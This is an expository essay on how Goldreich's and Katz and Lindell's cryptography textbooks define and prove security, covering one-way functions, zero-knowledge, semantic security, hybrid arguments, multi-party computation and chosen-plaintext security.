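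This rule makes some proofs much harder. Suppose every efficient algorithm fails to reverse a function $f$ on at least 1 percent of inputs, and an adversary is given the harder task of reversing the results of $f$ on 1,000 random inputs. The adversary can look at all the results together, so a proof can't bound its chance of success by $0.99^{1000}$, about one in 23,000, just by assuming that it works on each result separately. Goldreich discusses the mistake of making that assumption in the teaching notes he wrote for his *Foundations of Cryptography* course in autumn 2001, where he asks "what can be called reasonable when it comes to adversaries?"

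The correct proof is a reduction. To reverse a single value $f(x)$, you hide it among 999 values you computed yourself and run the adversary on all 1,000. You repeat this many times with fresh values, trying $f(x)$ in each of the 1,000 positions. If the adversary could reverse all 1,000 values even 2 percent of the time, this procedure would reverse $f$ on more than 99 percent of inputs, which contradicts the starting assumption. A bound of 2 percent is much weaker than one in 23,000, but it doesn't depend on how the adversary works.

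Goldreich argues against skipping the constructive stage and simply assuming that some scheme meets the definition, even though all these proofs rest on unproved assumptions. You would still have to write the definition, and people might not notice that it is impossible to meet. For example, a definition could require an encryption scheme to accept messages of any length and hide everything about them, including their length. No scheme can meet this harmless-sounding requirement, because long messages need long ciphertexts.

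When Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs, it was not obvious that any interesting ones existed. The first examples dealt with whether a number is a square modulo $N$. Researchers later showed, contrary to earlier belief, that if one-way functions exist, then every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Goldreich admits that the evidence for one-way functions is only the "combined beliefs of hundreds (or thousands) of researchers". A reduction at least replaces a new and doubtful assumption with an old and simple one, and produces a scheme that people can build.

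### The definitions in symbols

In the formulas below, $U_n$ is a uniformly random $n$-bit string. Efficient algorithms may use randomness. Each inequality must hold for every positive polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$, as in the definition of a negligible function.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For a function $f$ whose outputs are as long as its inputs, this means that some efficient algorithm computes $f$, and that for every efficient algorithm $A$

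$$\Pr[A(f(U_n)) \in f^{-1}(f(U_n))] < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(y)$ is the set of all inputs that $f$ maps to $y$. $A$ is given the output of $f$ on a random input, and it almost never finds any input that gives the same output. An input different from the original counts as success, just as any of the four square roots did in the toy version of Rabin's scheme. Because the input is random, $f$ must be hard to invert on almost all inputs. The conjecture that P is not equal to NP would not be enough to guarantee this, since it implies only that some problems are hard in the worst case.

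Computational indistinguishability compares two sequences of distributions, $X_n$ and $Y_n$, with one pair for each $n$. They are indistinguishable if for every efficient algorithm $D$

$$\left|\Pr[D(X_n) = 1] - \Pr[D(Y_n) = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

In words, $D$ receives one sample and outputs 1 or 0, and it outputs 1 almost equally often whichever of the two distributions the sample comes from. The definition uses sequences of distributions because an algorithm could have a complete table of any single finite distribution built in.

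A pseudorandom generator is an efficient algorithm $G$ that involves no randomness of its own and stretches $n$ bits into $\ell(n)$ bits, where $\ell(n) > n$. Its output on a random seed must be indistinguishable from a random string of the same length, so for every efficient $D$

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(U_n)) = 1] - \Pr[D(U_{\ell(n)}) = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

If $G$ turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings. The two distributions are therefore very different, and anyone with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed. The definition only requires that nobody can do so efficiently.

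In an interactive proof, a prover $P$ tries to convince an efficient verifier that a statement $x$ is true. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of true statements, and a cheating prover should almost never convince it of false ones. The proof is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier $V^*$, including one that departs from the rules, there is an efficient simulator $M^*$ such that for every true $x$

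$$\langle P, V^*(z)\rangle(x) \;\approx\; M^*(x, z).$$

The left side is whatever $V^*$ computes after interacting with the prover, and the right side is the output of the simulator, which never interacts with the prover. The sign $\approx$ means the two are computationally indistinguishable, and $z$ stands for anything the verifier knew beforehand. So the verifier can compute nothing after the interaction that it could not have computed alone.

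In Goldreich's standard example, the prover knows how to color the points of a graph with three colors so that every edge joins two different colors. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colors, puts each point's color in a locked box, and lets the verifier choose one edge. The prover then opens the two boxes at the ends of that edge, and the verifier checks that the colors differ. Goldreich suggests acting this out in class with one slide of the graph, small removable covers over the points, and six more slides, one for each way to assign the colors.

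If no such coloring exists, at least one edge must be wrong. In a graph with 100 edges, the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1 percent in each round, so the prover survives 1,000 rounds with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. We can multiply the probabilities this time because an honest verifier picks a fresh random edge in every round, so the prover's chance of surviving a round is at most 99 percent whatever happened before.

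The simulator works without a coloring. It guesses which edge the verifier will choose, puts two different random colors in the boxes at its ends, and fills the other boxes arbitrarily. If the verifier chooses another edge, the simulator starts again. The boxes are locked, so the verifier's choice can't depend on the guess, and about 100 attempts are enough on average. The successful attempt looks like a real round, in which the verifier sees two random, different colors. A cheating prover can't use this trick because it can't make a real verifier start again. For a digital version, Goldreich replaces the boxes with commitment schemes, which fix a value without revealing it.

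He defines semantic security in a similar way, as Goldreich explains at the start of the encryption chapter in *Foundations of Cryptography*. Let $X_n$ be a message drawn from any distribution, $f(X_n)$ the fact that the adversary wants to learn about it, and $h(X_n)$ whatever the adversary already knows about it. The scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient algorithm $A$ there is an efficient algorithm $A'$ such that, for every choice of distribution, $f$ and $h$,

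$$\Pr[A(E_e(X_n), |X_n|, h(X_n)) = f(X_n)] < \Pr[A'(|X_n|, h(X_n)) = f(X_n)] + \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

$E_e(X_n)$ is the encryption of the message under key $e$, and $|X_n|$ is the message's length. The formula omits a shared input that specifies the key length. Both algorithms try to compute the same fact about the message. Only $A$ receives the ciphertext, which gives it almost no advantage. For public-key encryption, $A$ also receives the public key.

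This definition differs slightly from the 1984 one. Goldwasser and Micali compared the adversary with the best possible guess made without the ciphertext, whereas Goldreich compares it with a second efficient algorithm that acts as a simulator. In the historical notes to his lectures, he says that his definitions differ technically from the 1984 ones but that all of them are equivalent, and that this form first appeared in his 1989 class notes and a 1993 paper. Newcomers who used the book therefore learned a version that came from a course. Goldreich told teachers about the change, although Kuhn expected textbook authors to hide such changes.

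### The hybrid argument

Goldreich proves that if no efficient algorithm can distinguish one sample of $X$ from one sample of $Y$, then none can distinguish 1,000 samples of $X$ from 1,000 samples of $Y$, provided that both distributions can be sampled efficiently. (The subscript $n$ is omitted from here on.) He uses a general form of the argument that Goldwasser and Micali had applied to bit-by-bit encryption.

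Let $D$ be an algorithm that receives $t$ samples, either all from $X$ or all from $Y$, and outputs 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ higher when they come from $X$. Let the hybrid $H_i$ be $i$ samples from $X$ followed by $t-i$ samples from $Y$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that $D$ outputs 1 on $H_i$.

1. $H_t$ contains only samples from $X$ and $H_0$ only samples from $Y$, so $p_t - p_0 = \varepsilon$.
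2. This difference is the sum of $t$ steps, $(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_t - p_{t-1})$. The average step is therefore $\varepsilon/t$, and at least one step is that large.
3. To test a single sample $s$, pick $i$ at random from $0$ to $t-1$. Draw $i$ samples from $X$, put $s$ after them, add $t-i-1$ samples from $Y$, and run $D$ on the list.
4. If $s$ came from $X$, the list is distributed like $H_{i+1}$, and if it came from $Y$, like $H_i$. Averaged over $i$, the test tells the two cases apart with advantage $\varepsilon/t$.

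An advantage of 0.01 on 1,000 samples thus gives an advantage of at least 0.00001 on one sample. When $t$ is a polynomial, a non-negligible $\varepsilon$ therefore contradicts the assumption about single samples. The loss in advantage can matter for fixed numbers, because confirming an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly ten thousand repeated trials, while confirming one of 0.00001 takes roughly ten billion.

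Goldreich warns teachers that some students will object at this point that $D$ was designed for lists that come entirely from one distribution, so there is no reason to expect it to behave sensibly on a mixture. He answers that it doesn't have to. $D$ is an algorithm, so it outputs 1 with some probability on any list, and the sum in step 2 comes to $\varepsilon$ whatever the values in between. Step 3 does need the condition about drawing samples. Without it the claim is false in general, which Goldreich takes as a lesson not to rush to conclusions about complex notions.

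The difficult part of a hybrid argument is usually choosing the hybrids. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built a pseudorandom function from a generator $G$ that doubles the length of its input. The key labels the root of a binary tree, and applying $G$ to a node's label gives the labels of its two children, one from each half of the result. The $n$ bits of an input select a path down the tree, and the label of the leaf at the end is the output. The tree has $2^n$ leaves, so replacing their labels with random strings one at a time would divide the adversary's advantage by $2^n$, leaving too little to contradict the security of $G$. The proof instead replaces a whole level at a time, which takes only $n$ steps. An efficient adversary can reach only polynomially many labels in any level, so the result about repeated samples applies to each step.

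### Two definitions of secure encryption

In the book, indistinguishability of encryptions means that for every family of polynomial-size circuits $C_n$ and every two messages $x$ and $y$ of the same length,

$$\left|\Pr[C_n(E_e(x)) = 1] - \Pr[C_n(E_e(y)) = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

A circuit in this sense is a program written for one key length. It may contain a polynomial amount of built-in information, even facts that nobody could compute efficiently. Goldreich allows this because it simplifies the proofs, and treats adversaries without this information in a separate advanced section.

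The more useful half of the equivalence is that indistinguishability implies semantic security. To prove it, we need to show that for any adversary $A$ that sees ciphertexts, there is an $A'$ that does almost as well without them. $A'$ generates its own key, encrypts a string of 1s as long as the real message, runs $A$ on the result and outputs $A$'s answer.

Suppose this failed, and that $A$ correctly identified orders to buy or sell 95 percent of the time while $A'$ did so only 70 percent of the time. The 25-point gap is an average over messages, so it is at least 25 points for some message $x$. Consider a circuit that contains $f(x)$ and $h(x)$ and, given a ciphertext, runs $A$ on it with $h(x)$ and outputs 1 if $A$ outputs $f(x)$. It outputs 1 at least 25 points more often on encryptions of $x$ than on encryptions of the dummy message, so the scheme does not have indistinguishable encryptions.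 The circuit needs only the one value $f(x)$, so the definition can allow an $f$ that no computer can evaluate.

For the converse, suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 60 percent of encryptions of $x$ and on 50 percent of encryptions of $y$. Let the message be $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. Let $f$ be 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and let $h$ be a description of the circuit, the same for both messages. An adversary $A$ can run the circuit on the ciphertext and give its output as the answer. This answer is right with probability $\tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.55$. An algorithm without the ciphertext gets the same length and the same $h$ in both cases, so it is right half the time. The scheme is therefore not semantically secure. In general, an advantage of $\delta$ in distinguishing gives an advantage of $\delta/2$ in guessing $f$.

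Goldreich keeps semantic security because readers can compare it with what they want from encryption, and indistinguishability because it is easier to use in proofs, since it doesn't involve $f$, $h$ or a second algorithm. For example, a short hybrid argument using indistinguishability proves that a public-key scheme that is secure for one message is also secure for many. The argument changes one message at a time, and it works because anyone can produce the other ciphertexts with the public key. He warns that a direct proof from semantic security may be "dreadful". In private-key encryption, security for one message does not imply security for many. A scheme without randomness can be secure for a single message, but if the sender repeats a message, an eavesdropper will see the same ciphertext twice.

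### Proofs that had never been written out

Goldreich says writing volume 1 was fun because he could mostly reorganize and explain existing texts. He usually could not do this for volume 2, where most of the work went into designing constructions and proofs that were "only inspired by existing texts". He thanks Yehuda Lindell, a former student, for greatly simplifying a scheme that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks, which made it feasible to present in the book.

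The biggest gap was in the chapter on protocols. In the 1980s Andrew Yao announced that two people can compute any function of their secret inputs and learn only the result. Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson extended this to any number of parties in 1987. Such a protocol is secure if an adversary can achieve only what it could if a trusted person did the computing. If a majority of the parties are honest, one version of the theorem guarantees that everyone gets the result. Otherwise, a cheater may learn the result and stop the protocol before the others learn it.

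The construction first handles parties who follow the rules but may study everything they see. Two parties hold each secret bit $a$ as random shares $a_1$ and $a_2$, one each, with $a = a_1 + a_2$, where $1 + 1$ counts as 0. They can add two secret bits by adding their own shares. To multiply $a$ by $b$, they need new shares with $c_1 + c_2 = (a_1 + a_2)(b_1 + b_2)$. The first party picks $c_1$ at random and works out the correct $c_2$ for each of the four possible pairs $(a_2, b_2)$. For example, if $a_1 = 1$, $b_1 = 0$ and $c_1 = 1$, the list for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is 1, 0, 1, 1. The second party then gets the entry for its own pair by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one item from a list, learns nothing about the others and does not reveal which item it took. Any computation can be broken down into additions and multiplications of this kind.

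The protocol needs a second layer to handle parties who break the rules. The parties all commit to their inputs at the start, generate random bits jointly, and attach to every message a zero-knowledge proof that it is what the protocol prescribes. This is one reason the zero-knowledge chapter comes so early in the work.

By 1998 researchers had proved similar theorems in several other settings. But *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998), a long manuscript that Goldreich put on the web, begins with the complaint that full proofs of the basic results "are not to be found". He took the details of Yao's construction from talks. He says that "too little thought was put into the writing" of the 1987 paper, which he had co-written, and that it was very terse about how to deal with parties who break the rules. Two colleagues had demanded that he write the manuscript, whose proofs he describes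 as "almost full". In the last revision, of October 2002, he pointed out flaws without correcting them and referred readers to the draft chapter for volume 2.

It seems fair, then, to credit volume 2 with the first full proof of the theorem in print, although most of that proof had been online for six years. The claim that nobody had published one earlier comes from Goldreich himself, but he was in a good position to know, and it does not flatter him. The claim does not cover a related theorem from the 1980s, which gives the parties private channels and makes no assumptions about computational difficulty. The book treats that theorem in six pages. On his web page for the volume, *The Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2004) later added a reference to a full 2011 proof by Gilad Asharov and Yehuda Lindell.

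Kuhn's account of textbooks only partly fits this case. Researchers relied on the theorem for more than ten years without a complete written proof, much as Kuhn would expect of people who share a paradigm. But he described textbooks as recording finished achievements, and Goldreich had to complete the proof himself for his textbook.

### Definitions corrected along the way

Writing out the proofs exposed errors in the definitions. In the 1998 manuscript, Goldreich claimed that two definitions of private computation were equivalent. One requires a simulator that can reproduce what each party sees. The other compares the real protocol, including everyone's outputs, with a computation by a trusted person. The definitions agree when the inputs determine the result but can differ when the result is random. Suppose a protocol should give Alice a random bit and Bob nothing, but Alice tosses a coin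 and sends Bob the outcome. The simpler definition classifies this protocol as private because Bob could have produced a random bit alone, even though he now knows Alice's secret output. Goldreich strengthened the definition in the next version.

Another correction concerned trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange their domain and that anyone with a secret, the trapdoor, can reverse. The usual definition requires that nobody else can reverse them at a random point. In oblivious transfer, however, the receiver has to choose some points at random and still be unable to reverse them, even though it knows the coin tosses that produced them. Those coin tosses may be enough to compute the inverses. For instance, an algorithm could choose a random point by picking $x$ and outputting $f(x)$, so anyone who saw the coin tosses would know $x$. Goldreich therefore introduced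 "enhanced" trapdoor permutations, which remain hard to reverse even for someone who knows the coin tosses. He put the definition in an appendix to volume 2 that contains twenty pages of corrections and additions to volume 1.

The corrections continued after publication. Jonathan Katz noticed that enhanced trapdoor permutations seemed insufficient for another construction in the book, non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, and Goldreich described a "doubly enhanced" version in a November 2008 note. Ron Rothblum found that the book's oblivious transfer protocol works as described only for lists of two items. Longer lists require a modified protocol or a stronger assumption. Other items on Goldreich's list of corrections are simple slips, such as a page where "authenticated" and "unauthenticated" key exchange are swapped.

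In the manuscript, Goldreich calls his definition of secure computation reasonable but "not necessarily an ultimate one", and he disagrees with colleagues who believed in a single correct approach. He points out that researchers had proposed two appealing but fundamentally incomparable definitions for three or more parties. Students who learned the subject from his chapter would still have met one of them first, in full detail.

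### Omissions and reception

Goldreich set out to show that cryptographic problems can be solved in principle, and he says the work attempts to offer only theoretical foundations. For practical schemes he refers readers to the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*. The chapters on encryption and signatures each have only a page or two on popular schemes. In his lectures he deliberately presents RSA as an example of a family of one-way functions rather than as an encryption scheme. He does not recommend the general protocols for practical use either. In the manuscript he chose simple, inefficient versions on purpose because he saw little point in optimizing a proof of possibility.

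The main treatment of encryption also assumes an adversary who only eavesdrops. Chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext attacks get about fifty pages, but Goldreich marks them as advanced, and his one-semester plan includes at most an overview of them. A student could therefore finish the course without studying a definition of encryption against an active attacker.

Eran Tromer reviewed the first volume of *Foundations of Cryptography* in 2001. He called its style "a tour de force of didactic sensitivity" and praised the exercises, but thought the volume did not stand well on its own because it lacked encryption and signatures. He wrote that people mainly interested in applications might find it too abstract, and that it relates to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* as organic chemistry does to cooking. Tromer disclosed that he was a graduate student at Goldreich's institute and a teaching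 assistant for a course based on the book, so his praise counts for less than his reservations.

Other teachers used the volumes mainly as a source of definitions and complete proofs. In *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, written for a Boston University course, Leo Reyzin credits semantic security to the 1984 paper but says his definition follows Goldreich's 2004 volume. He doesn't prove its equivalence with indistinguishability in class, and sends students to the book for "all the details". Similarly, Benny Pinkas's 2015 lecture at Bar-Ilan University, *The GMW and BMR Multi-Party Protocols*, cites the protocols chapter and covers only parties who follow the rules. At MIT, the *Readings* list for a 2005 graduate course suggested volume 1 and the notes by Goldwasser and Bellare, then listed original papers, including the 1984 one.

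## Katz and Lindell's Introduction to Modern Cryptography, from 2007

Goldreich wrote about foundations and sent readers who wanted practical schemes to the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*. Jonathan Katz of the University of Maryland and Yehuda Lindell of Bar-Ilan University tried to serve both kinds of reader with *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, published in 2007. In the preface, they say they wrote it for undergraduate and graduate courses, for people studying alone, and as a reference for practitioners. They treat "applied cryptography" and "provable security" together, describing widely used schemes and saying which definition each one meets, usually with a proof.

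Katz and Lindell expect readers to have taken one course in algorithms and one in discrete mathematics, and to have seen some college-level proofs. They think their book's rigor doesn't make it harder than less rigorous books, because a scheme's design is easier to understand once its goal is clear. Salil Vadhan and Alon Rosen tried out the text in an introductory course at Harvard.

Katz and Lindell estimate that the core material takes 30 to 35 hours of undergraduate teaching. They star every section a teacher can skip, so the unstarred sections show what they thought a newcomer had to know. They left chosen-ciphertext attacks unstarred, although Goldreich had treated the topic as advanced. They starred the formal definition of semantic security and the whole chapter containing Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme. A student on the core course would therefore learn indistinguishability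 as the working definition and might never see semantic security, the other 1984 definition, written out.

### Three principles

In the opening chapter, Katz and Lindell break several historical ciphers and then set out three principles of modern cryptography. They tell the reader to begin every problem with an exact definition of security, to state any unproven assumption precisely and keep it as weak as possible, and to prove rigorously that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption is true.

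Katz and Lindell give reasons for wanting definitions even if nobody ever proved anything with them. Without a definition, designers may stop when they run out of patience, whether or not they have reached their goal. A programmer who needs encryption inside a larger system can't tell whether a given scheme is good enough, or whether a weaker and faster one would do. Two schemes can be compared only by speed, which is pointless if one of them is insecure.

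Katz and Lindell prefer to base a proof on a simple assumption, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem, rather than assume that the scheme itself is secure. The second assumption would also be precise, and it would make the proof trivial. Goldreich had objected to it because people might not notice when a definition is impossible to meet. Katz and Lindell object that a simple assumption is easier to study and refute, so it means more if it survives years of scrutiny. Many schemes can also share one simple assumption, and if a particular function turns out to be weak, engineers can substitute another and keep the schemes that use it.

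Katz and Lindell first build encryption and message authentication from pseudorandom functions, without explaining how to construct those functions. They then describe block ciphers that people use as pseudorandom functions. Only later, in a starred chapter, do they construct pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. Goldreich had started with one-way functions and reached encryption in lecture 16.

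Katz and Lindell argue that proofs are needed because nobody can test a cipher for security as they would test other software. A cipher that decrypts correctly and produces garbled-looking output passes the obvious tests but can still provide no security. Most software also works well enough because its users don't try to make it fail, whereas attackers try to break ciphers.

### Five answers to one question

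Katz and Lindell say they have asked students many times how to define secure encryption, and that the same five answers come up, often in the same order.

The usual first definition of secure encryption, that no adversary can find the key from a ciphertext, is too weak. A scheme that ignores its key and transmits the message unchanged meets this definition because the ciphertext contains no information about the key, yet anyone can read the message.

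Students then suggest defining security to mean that no adversary can find the message. A scheme that reveals 90 percent of every message and hides the rest meets this definition. In an employment contract, which is mostly standard text, the salary may be the only thing worth hiding, and it may well be in the 90 percent that is revealed. Katz and Lindell remark that some texts on cryptography use this definition. Denning's book, for example, counted only the recovery of the key or the whole message as a break.

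The next definition the book considers is too weak. It requires that no adversary can determine any single character of the message, but a scheme could hide every digit of a salary and still reveal whether the salary is above or below $100,000.

Next, students propose that a scheme is secure if no adversary can derive any meaningful information about the message. But "meaningful" is undefined, and what counts as meaningful depends on the application. Programmers put encryption into general-purpose libraries, and nobody can foresee all the uses of those libraries. Katz and Lindell conclude that a definition should suffice for all potential applications.

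The last answer is that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext, which removes the need to decide which facts about the message matter.

Taken literally, the last answer is too strong. If every message begins with a 0, anyone can compute the first bit without looking at the ciphertext. The book's formal definition of semantic security, like Goldreich's, therefore compares an adversary that has the ciphertext with one that has only the message's length and any outside information. An eavesdropper who sees an encrypted salary may still learn whether it has five digits or six, so Katz and Lindell advise padding messages whose length is sensitive.

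The sequence also teaches students to test a proposed definition by looking for a scheme that satisfies its wording but obviously defeats its purpose. The scheme can be absurd, because a definition that admits an absurd scheme may also admit a subtly bad one. Students tend to object that they didn't mean to allow such a scheme, and Katz and Lindell reply that this is the point, since it is hard to write down what one means.

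The method also works for other tasks, such as message authentication. The sender attaches a short tag, computed with a secret key, to each message so that the receiver can detect forgeries. Defining a scheme as secure if no adversary can find the key would be too weak. A scheme that attaches the tag 0000 to every message would meet that definition because it reveals nothing about the key, yet anyone could forge messages with it. A student who had memorized only the definition of secure encryption would have no particular reason to think of this counterexample.

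Katz and Lindell don't say how many students gave each answer, and they probably tidied the order for teaching. The passage sets out rejected definitions and explains what is wrong with them, which Kuhn would not have expected, since he claimed that textbooks conceal discarded ideas. But apart from the remark about unnamed texts, it attributes the definitions to students, so a reader wouldn't learn that professionals had worked with the first two for decades.

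### One experiment, many definitions

All five answers are about what counts as a break. Katz and Lindell specify the adversary's power, together with the break, by describing an experiment in numbered steps. They introduce it in *Perfectly Secret Encryption*, the second chapter of the book's second edition, and use it again in the next chapter with a different requirement at the end. The version for an adversary $A$ that eavesdrops on a private-key scheme $\Pi$ with key length $n$ is:

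1. $A$ learns $n$ and chooses two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ of the same length.
2. The challenger generates a key $k$, tosses a fair coin to pick a bit $b$, and gives $A$ the ciphertext $c = \mathrm{Enc}_k(m_b)$.
3. $A$ outputs a bit $b'$, its guess at $b$.
4. The result is 1 if $b' = b$, in which case $A$ succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

The book states that the key is generated and the coin is tossed, without naming a challenger who does these things. Lecturers often add one. In *CPA Security and Pseudorandom Functions*, a set of slides from Nanjing University, Zhong and Zhang (2023) have a challenger $C$ who exchanges messages with $A$.

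A single sentence then turns the experiment into a definition. The scheme has indistinguishable encryptions in the presence of an eavesdropper if for every efficient adversary $A$ there is a negligible function $\mathrm{negl}$ such that, for all $n$,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{PrivK}^{\mathrm{eav}}_{A,\Pi}(n) = 1] \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

PrivK stands for private-key encryption, and "eav" for eavesdropping. In Goldreich's version, the condition covers every pair of messages, and the adversary is a circuit that may contain built-in information. In Katz and Lindell's version, the adversary is an ordinary efficient algorithm and has to find the two messages itself, like the message-finder of 1984.

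Students meet this definition after a stricter one, Shannon's perfect secrecy, which is equivalent to requiring that every adversary, however powerful, succeeds in essentially the same experiment with probability exactly one half. Katz and Lindell prove that a perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many keys as messages, so keys of fixed length must be at least as long as the message. The computational definition relaxes perfect secrecy in the two ways described earlier, by considering only efficient adversaries and allowing them a negligible advantage. A 128-bit key can then protect a one-megabyte file.

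Katz and Lindell describe concrete security too, but they chose the asymptotic style for the book. They illustrate it with an invented scheme that takes honest users $10^6 \cdot n^2$ computer cycles to run. An adversary that runs for $10^8 \cdot n^4$ cycles breaks it with probability at most $2^{-n/2}$. On 2 GHz computers with $n = 80$, the users wait 3.2 seconds, and the adversary works for about three weeks to have a chance of at most $2^{-40}$. Faster computers make the adversary's job harder if the users raise $n$ to match. If everyone has 8 GHz computers, the users can raise $n$ to 160 and still wait 3.2 seconds, while the adversary works for more than 13 weeks to have a chance of at most $2^{-80}$.

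### Chosen-plaintext attacks

The eavesdropping experiment allows the adversary to see one ciphertext. Katz and Lindell use examples from the Second World War to argue that real attackers can do more. In May 1942, American naval codebreakers had partly decoded a Japanese message about an attack on a place called "AF". They believed AF was Midway Island, but planners in Washington disagreed. The codebreakers had the forces at Midway report that their fresh water was running low, and the Japanese soon told their superiors that AF was low on water. The Americans had, in effect, got the Japanese to encrypt the word "Midway". The British similarly laid mines at chosen places so that the Germans would encrypt the locations.

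To model this, Katz and Lindell give the adversary an encryption oracle, an imaginary box that contains the key and encrypts any message put into it. The chosen-plaintext experiment is:

1. The challenger generates a key $k$.
2. $A$ learns $n$, has the oracle encrypt as many messages as it likes, and then chooses $m_0$ and $m_1$ of the same length.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick $b$ and gives $A$ the ciphertext $c = \mathrm{Enc}_k(m_b)$.
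4. $A$ may go on using the oracle, and finally outputs $b'$.
5. The result is 1 if $b' = b$, and 0 otherwise.

The sentence that follows is the same as before, with "cpa" in place of "eav". (Adding a second box that decrypts anything except $c$ gives the chosen-ciphertext version.)

A scheme cannot meet this definition if it always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext under a given key. The adversary can have the oracle encrypt $m_0$ and compare the result with $c$. The same attack works on textbook RSA, where the adversary needs no oracle because anyone can encrypt with the public key. Private-key encryption must therefore be randomized too. A scheme that meets the definition also stays secure when the adversary sees many ciphertexts under one key. *Pseudorandom Functions and CPA Security*, a set of course notes from the University of Miami, states this result and cites the theorem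 by number in Katz and Lindell's second edition.

### The standard proof

The usual first example of a scheme that meets the chosen-plaintext definition uses a pseudorandom function $F$. No efficient adversary can tell $F$ from a random function if it can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The scheme also uses XOR, written $\oplus$, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing a string with the same second string twice restores the original.

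The sender and receiver share a random $n$-bit key $k$. To encrypt an $n$-bit message $m$, the sender picks a random $n$-bit string $r$ and transmits the pair

$$(r,\; F_k(r) \oplus m).$$

The receiver computes $F_k(r)$ from $r$ and the key, then XORs it with the second part of the ciphertext to recover $m$. Suppose $n = 4$, the message is 1100, the sender picks $r = 0110$, and $F_k(0110) = 1011$. The ciphertext is (0110, 0111). The sender picks a new $r$ each time, so encrypting the same message again almost always gives a different ciphertext when $n$ is large. *Lecture 5*, from a Princeton course, also uses a random $r$ and a pseudorandom function to achieve chosen-plaintext security.

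The proof first imagines that the two parties use a truly random function $f$ instead of $F_k$. They couldn't do this in practice, because writing down such a function for $n = 128$ would take $2^{128}$ entries. But if an adversary $A$ did noticeably better or worse against the real scheme than against this ideal one, we could use $A$ to build an algorithm $D$ that tells $F_k$ from a random function. $D$ has access to a sealed box containing one or the other, and it runs the whole experiment for $A$:

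1. Whenever $A$ wants a message $m$ encrypted, $D$ picks a random $r$, puts it into the box, gets back a string $y$, and gives $A$ the pair $(r, y \oplus m)$.
2. When $A$ names $m_0$ and $m_1$, $D$ tosses a coin for $b$ and encrypts $m_b$ in the same way, using a random string $r^*$.
3. When $A$ outputs its guess $b'$, $D$ outputs 1 if $b' = b$ and 0 otherwise.

If the box contains $F_k$, then $A$ receives exactly what it would receive when attacking the real scheme, so $D$ outputs 1 with the probability that $A$ breaks the real scheme. If the box contains a random function, $D$ outputs 1 with the probability that $A$ breaks the ideal scheme. $D$ is efficient because $A$ is, and $F$ is pseudorandom, so the two probabilities differ by a negligible amount.

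In the ideal scheme, if the string $r^*$ did not appear in any of the oracle's answers, then $f(r^*)$ is uniformly random and independent of everything $A$ has seen. As in the one-time pad, XORing a message with this string gives every possible result with equal probability, whichever message was encrypted. $A$ therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly one half.

If $r^*$ did come up, $A$ can win for certain. In the four-bit example, suppose $A$ had earlier asked for an encryption of 0000 and received (0110, 1011). It would then know that $f(0110) = 1011$, and could decrypt any ciphertext beginning with 0110. But each of the oracle's answers uses $r^*$ with probability only $2^{-n}$, so if $A$ makes at most $q$ queries, the probability that any of them does is at most $q/2^n$. $A$'s chance of success against the ideal scheme is therefore at most $1/2 + q/2^n$. *CPA and PRF*, a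 set of slides from Paderborn University, states this bound as a separate claim. Adding the difference between the two schemes gives

$$\Pr[\mathrm{PrivK}^{\mathrm{cpa}}_{A,\Pi}(n) = 1] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(n)}{2^n} + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

An efficient adversary makes only polynomially many queries, so $q(n)/2^n$ is negligible and the scheme is secure.

With $n = 128$ and $q = 2^{40}$, about a trillion queries, the middle term is $2^{-88}$. The last term may well be larger. If $F$ is the Advanced Encryption Standard, the attack described earlier for DES, which looks for repeated outputs, has an advantage of about $2^{-49}$ after $2^{40}$ queries, so no general bound on the last term can be smaller than that. The asymptotic theorem is still correct, but someone who read only the middle term would overestimate the guarantee by a factor of about $2^{39}$.

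The proof replaces the pseudorandom object with a random one, calculates the adversary's chance of success by simple probability, and uses a reduction to show that the replacement made almost no difference. Katz and Lindell use the same plan earlier in their chapter on private-key encryption, for a simpler scheme that stretches the key with a pseudorandom generator and XORs the result with the message. They also give a general recipe for reductions, which mainly requires that the attacking algorithm, when run as a subroutine, be given what it would get in a real attack, or something close to it. Otherwise the algorithm may behave differently, and we could conclude nothing from its success rate.

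### Exercises

Many of the exercises put the student in the adversary's place. One uses the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by an amount set by the corresponding letter of the key, repeating the key if it is shorter than the message. Messages have three letters, and the key has one, two or three random letters, with each length equally likely. The adversary chooses the messages aab and abb. It guesses that aab was encrypted if the first two letters of the ciphertext are equal, and abb if they differ. Students work out how often it succeeds.

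If the message is aab, a one-letter key always makes the first two ciphertext letters equal, and a longer key does so one time in 26, so the adversary is right with probability $\frac13 + \frac23 \cdot \frac1{26} = \frac{14}{39}$. If the message is abb, a one-letter key never makes them equal, and a longer key does so one time in 26, so the adversary is right with probability $\frac{38}{39}$. The average of the two probabilities is $\frac23$.

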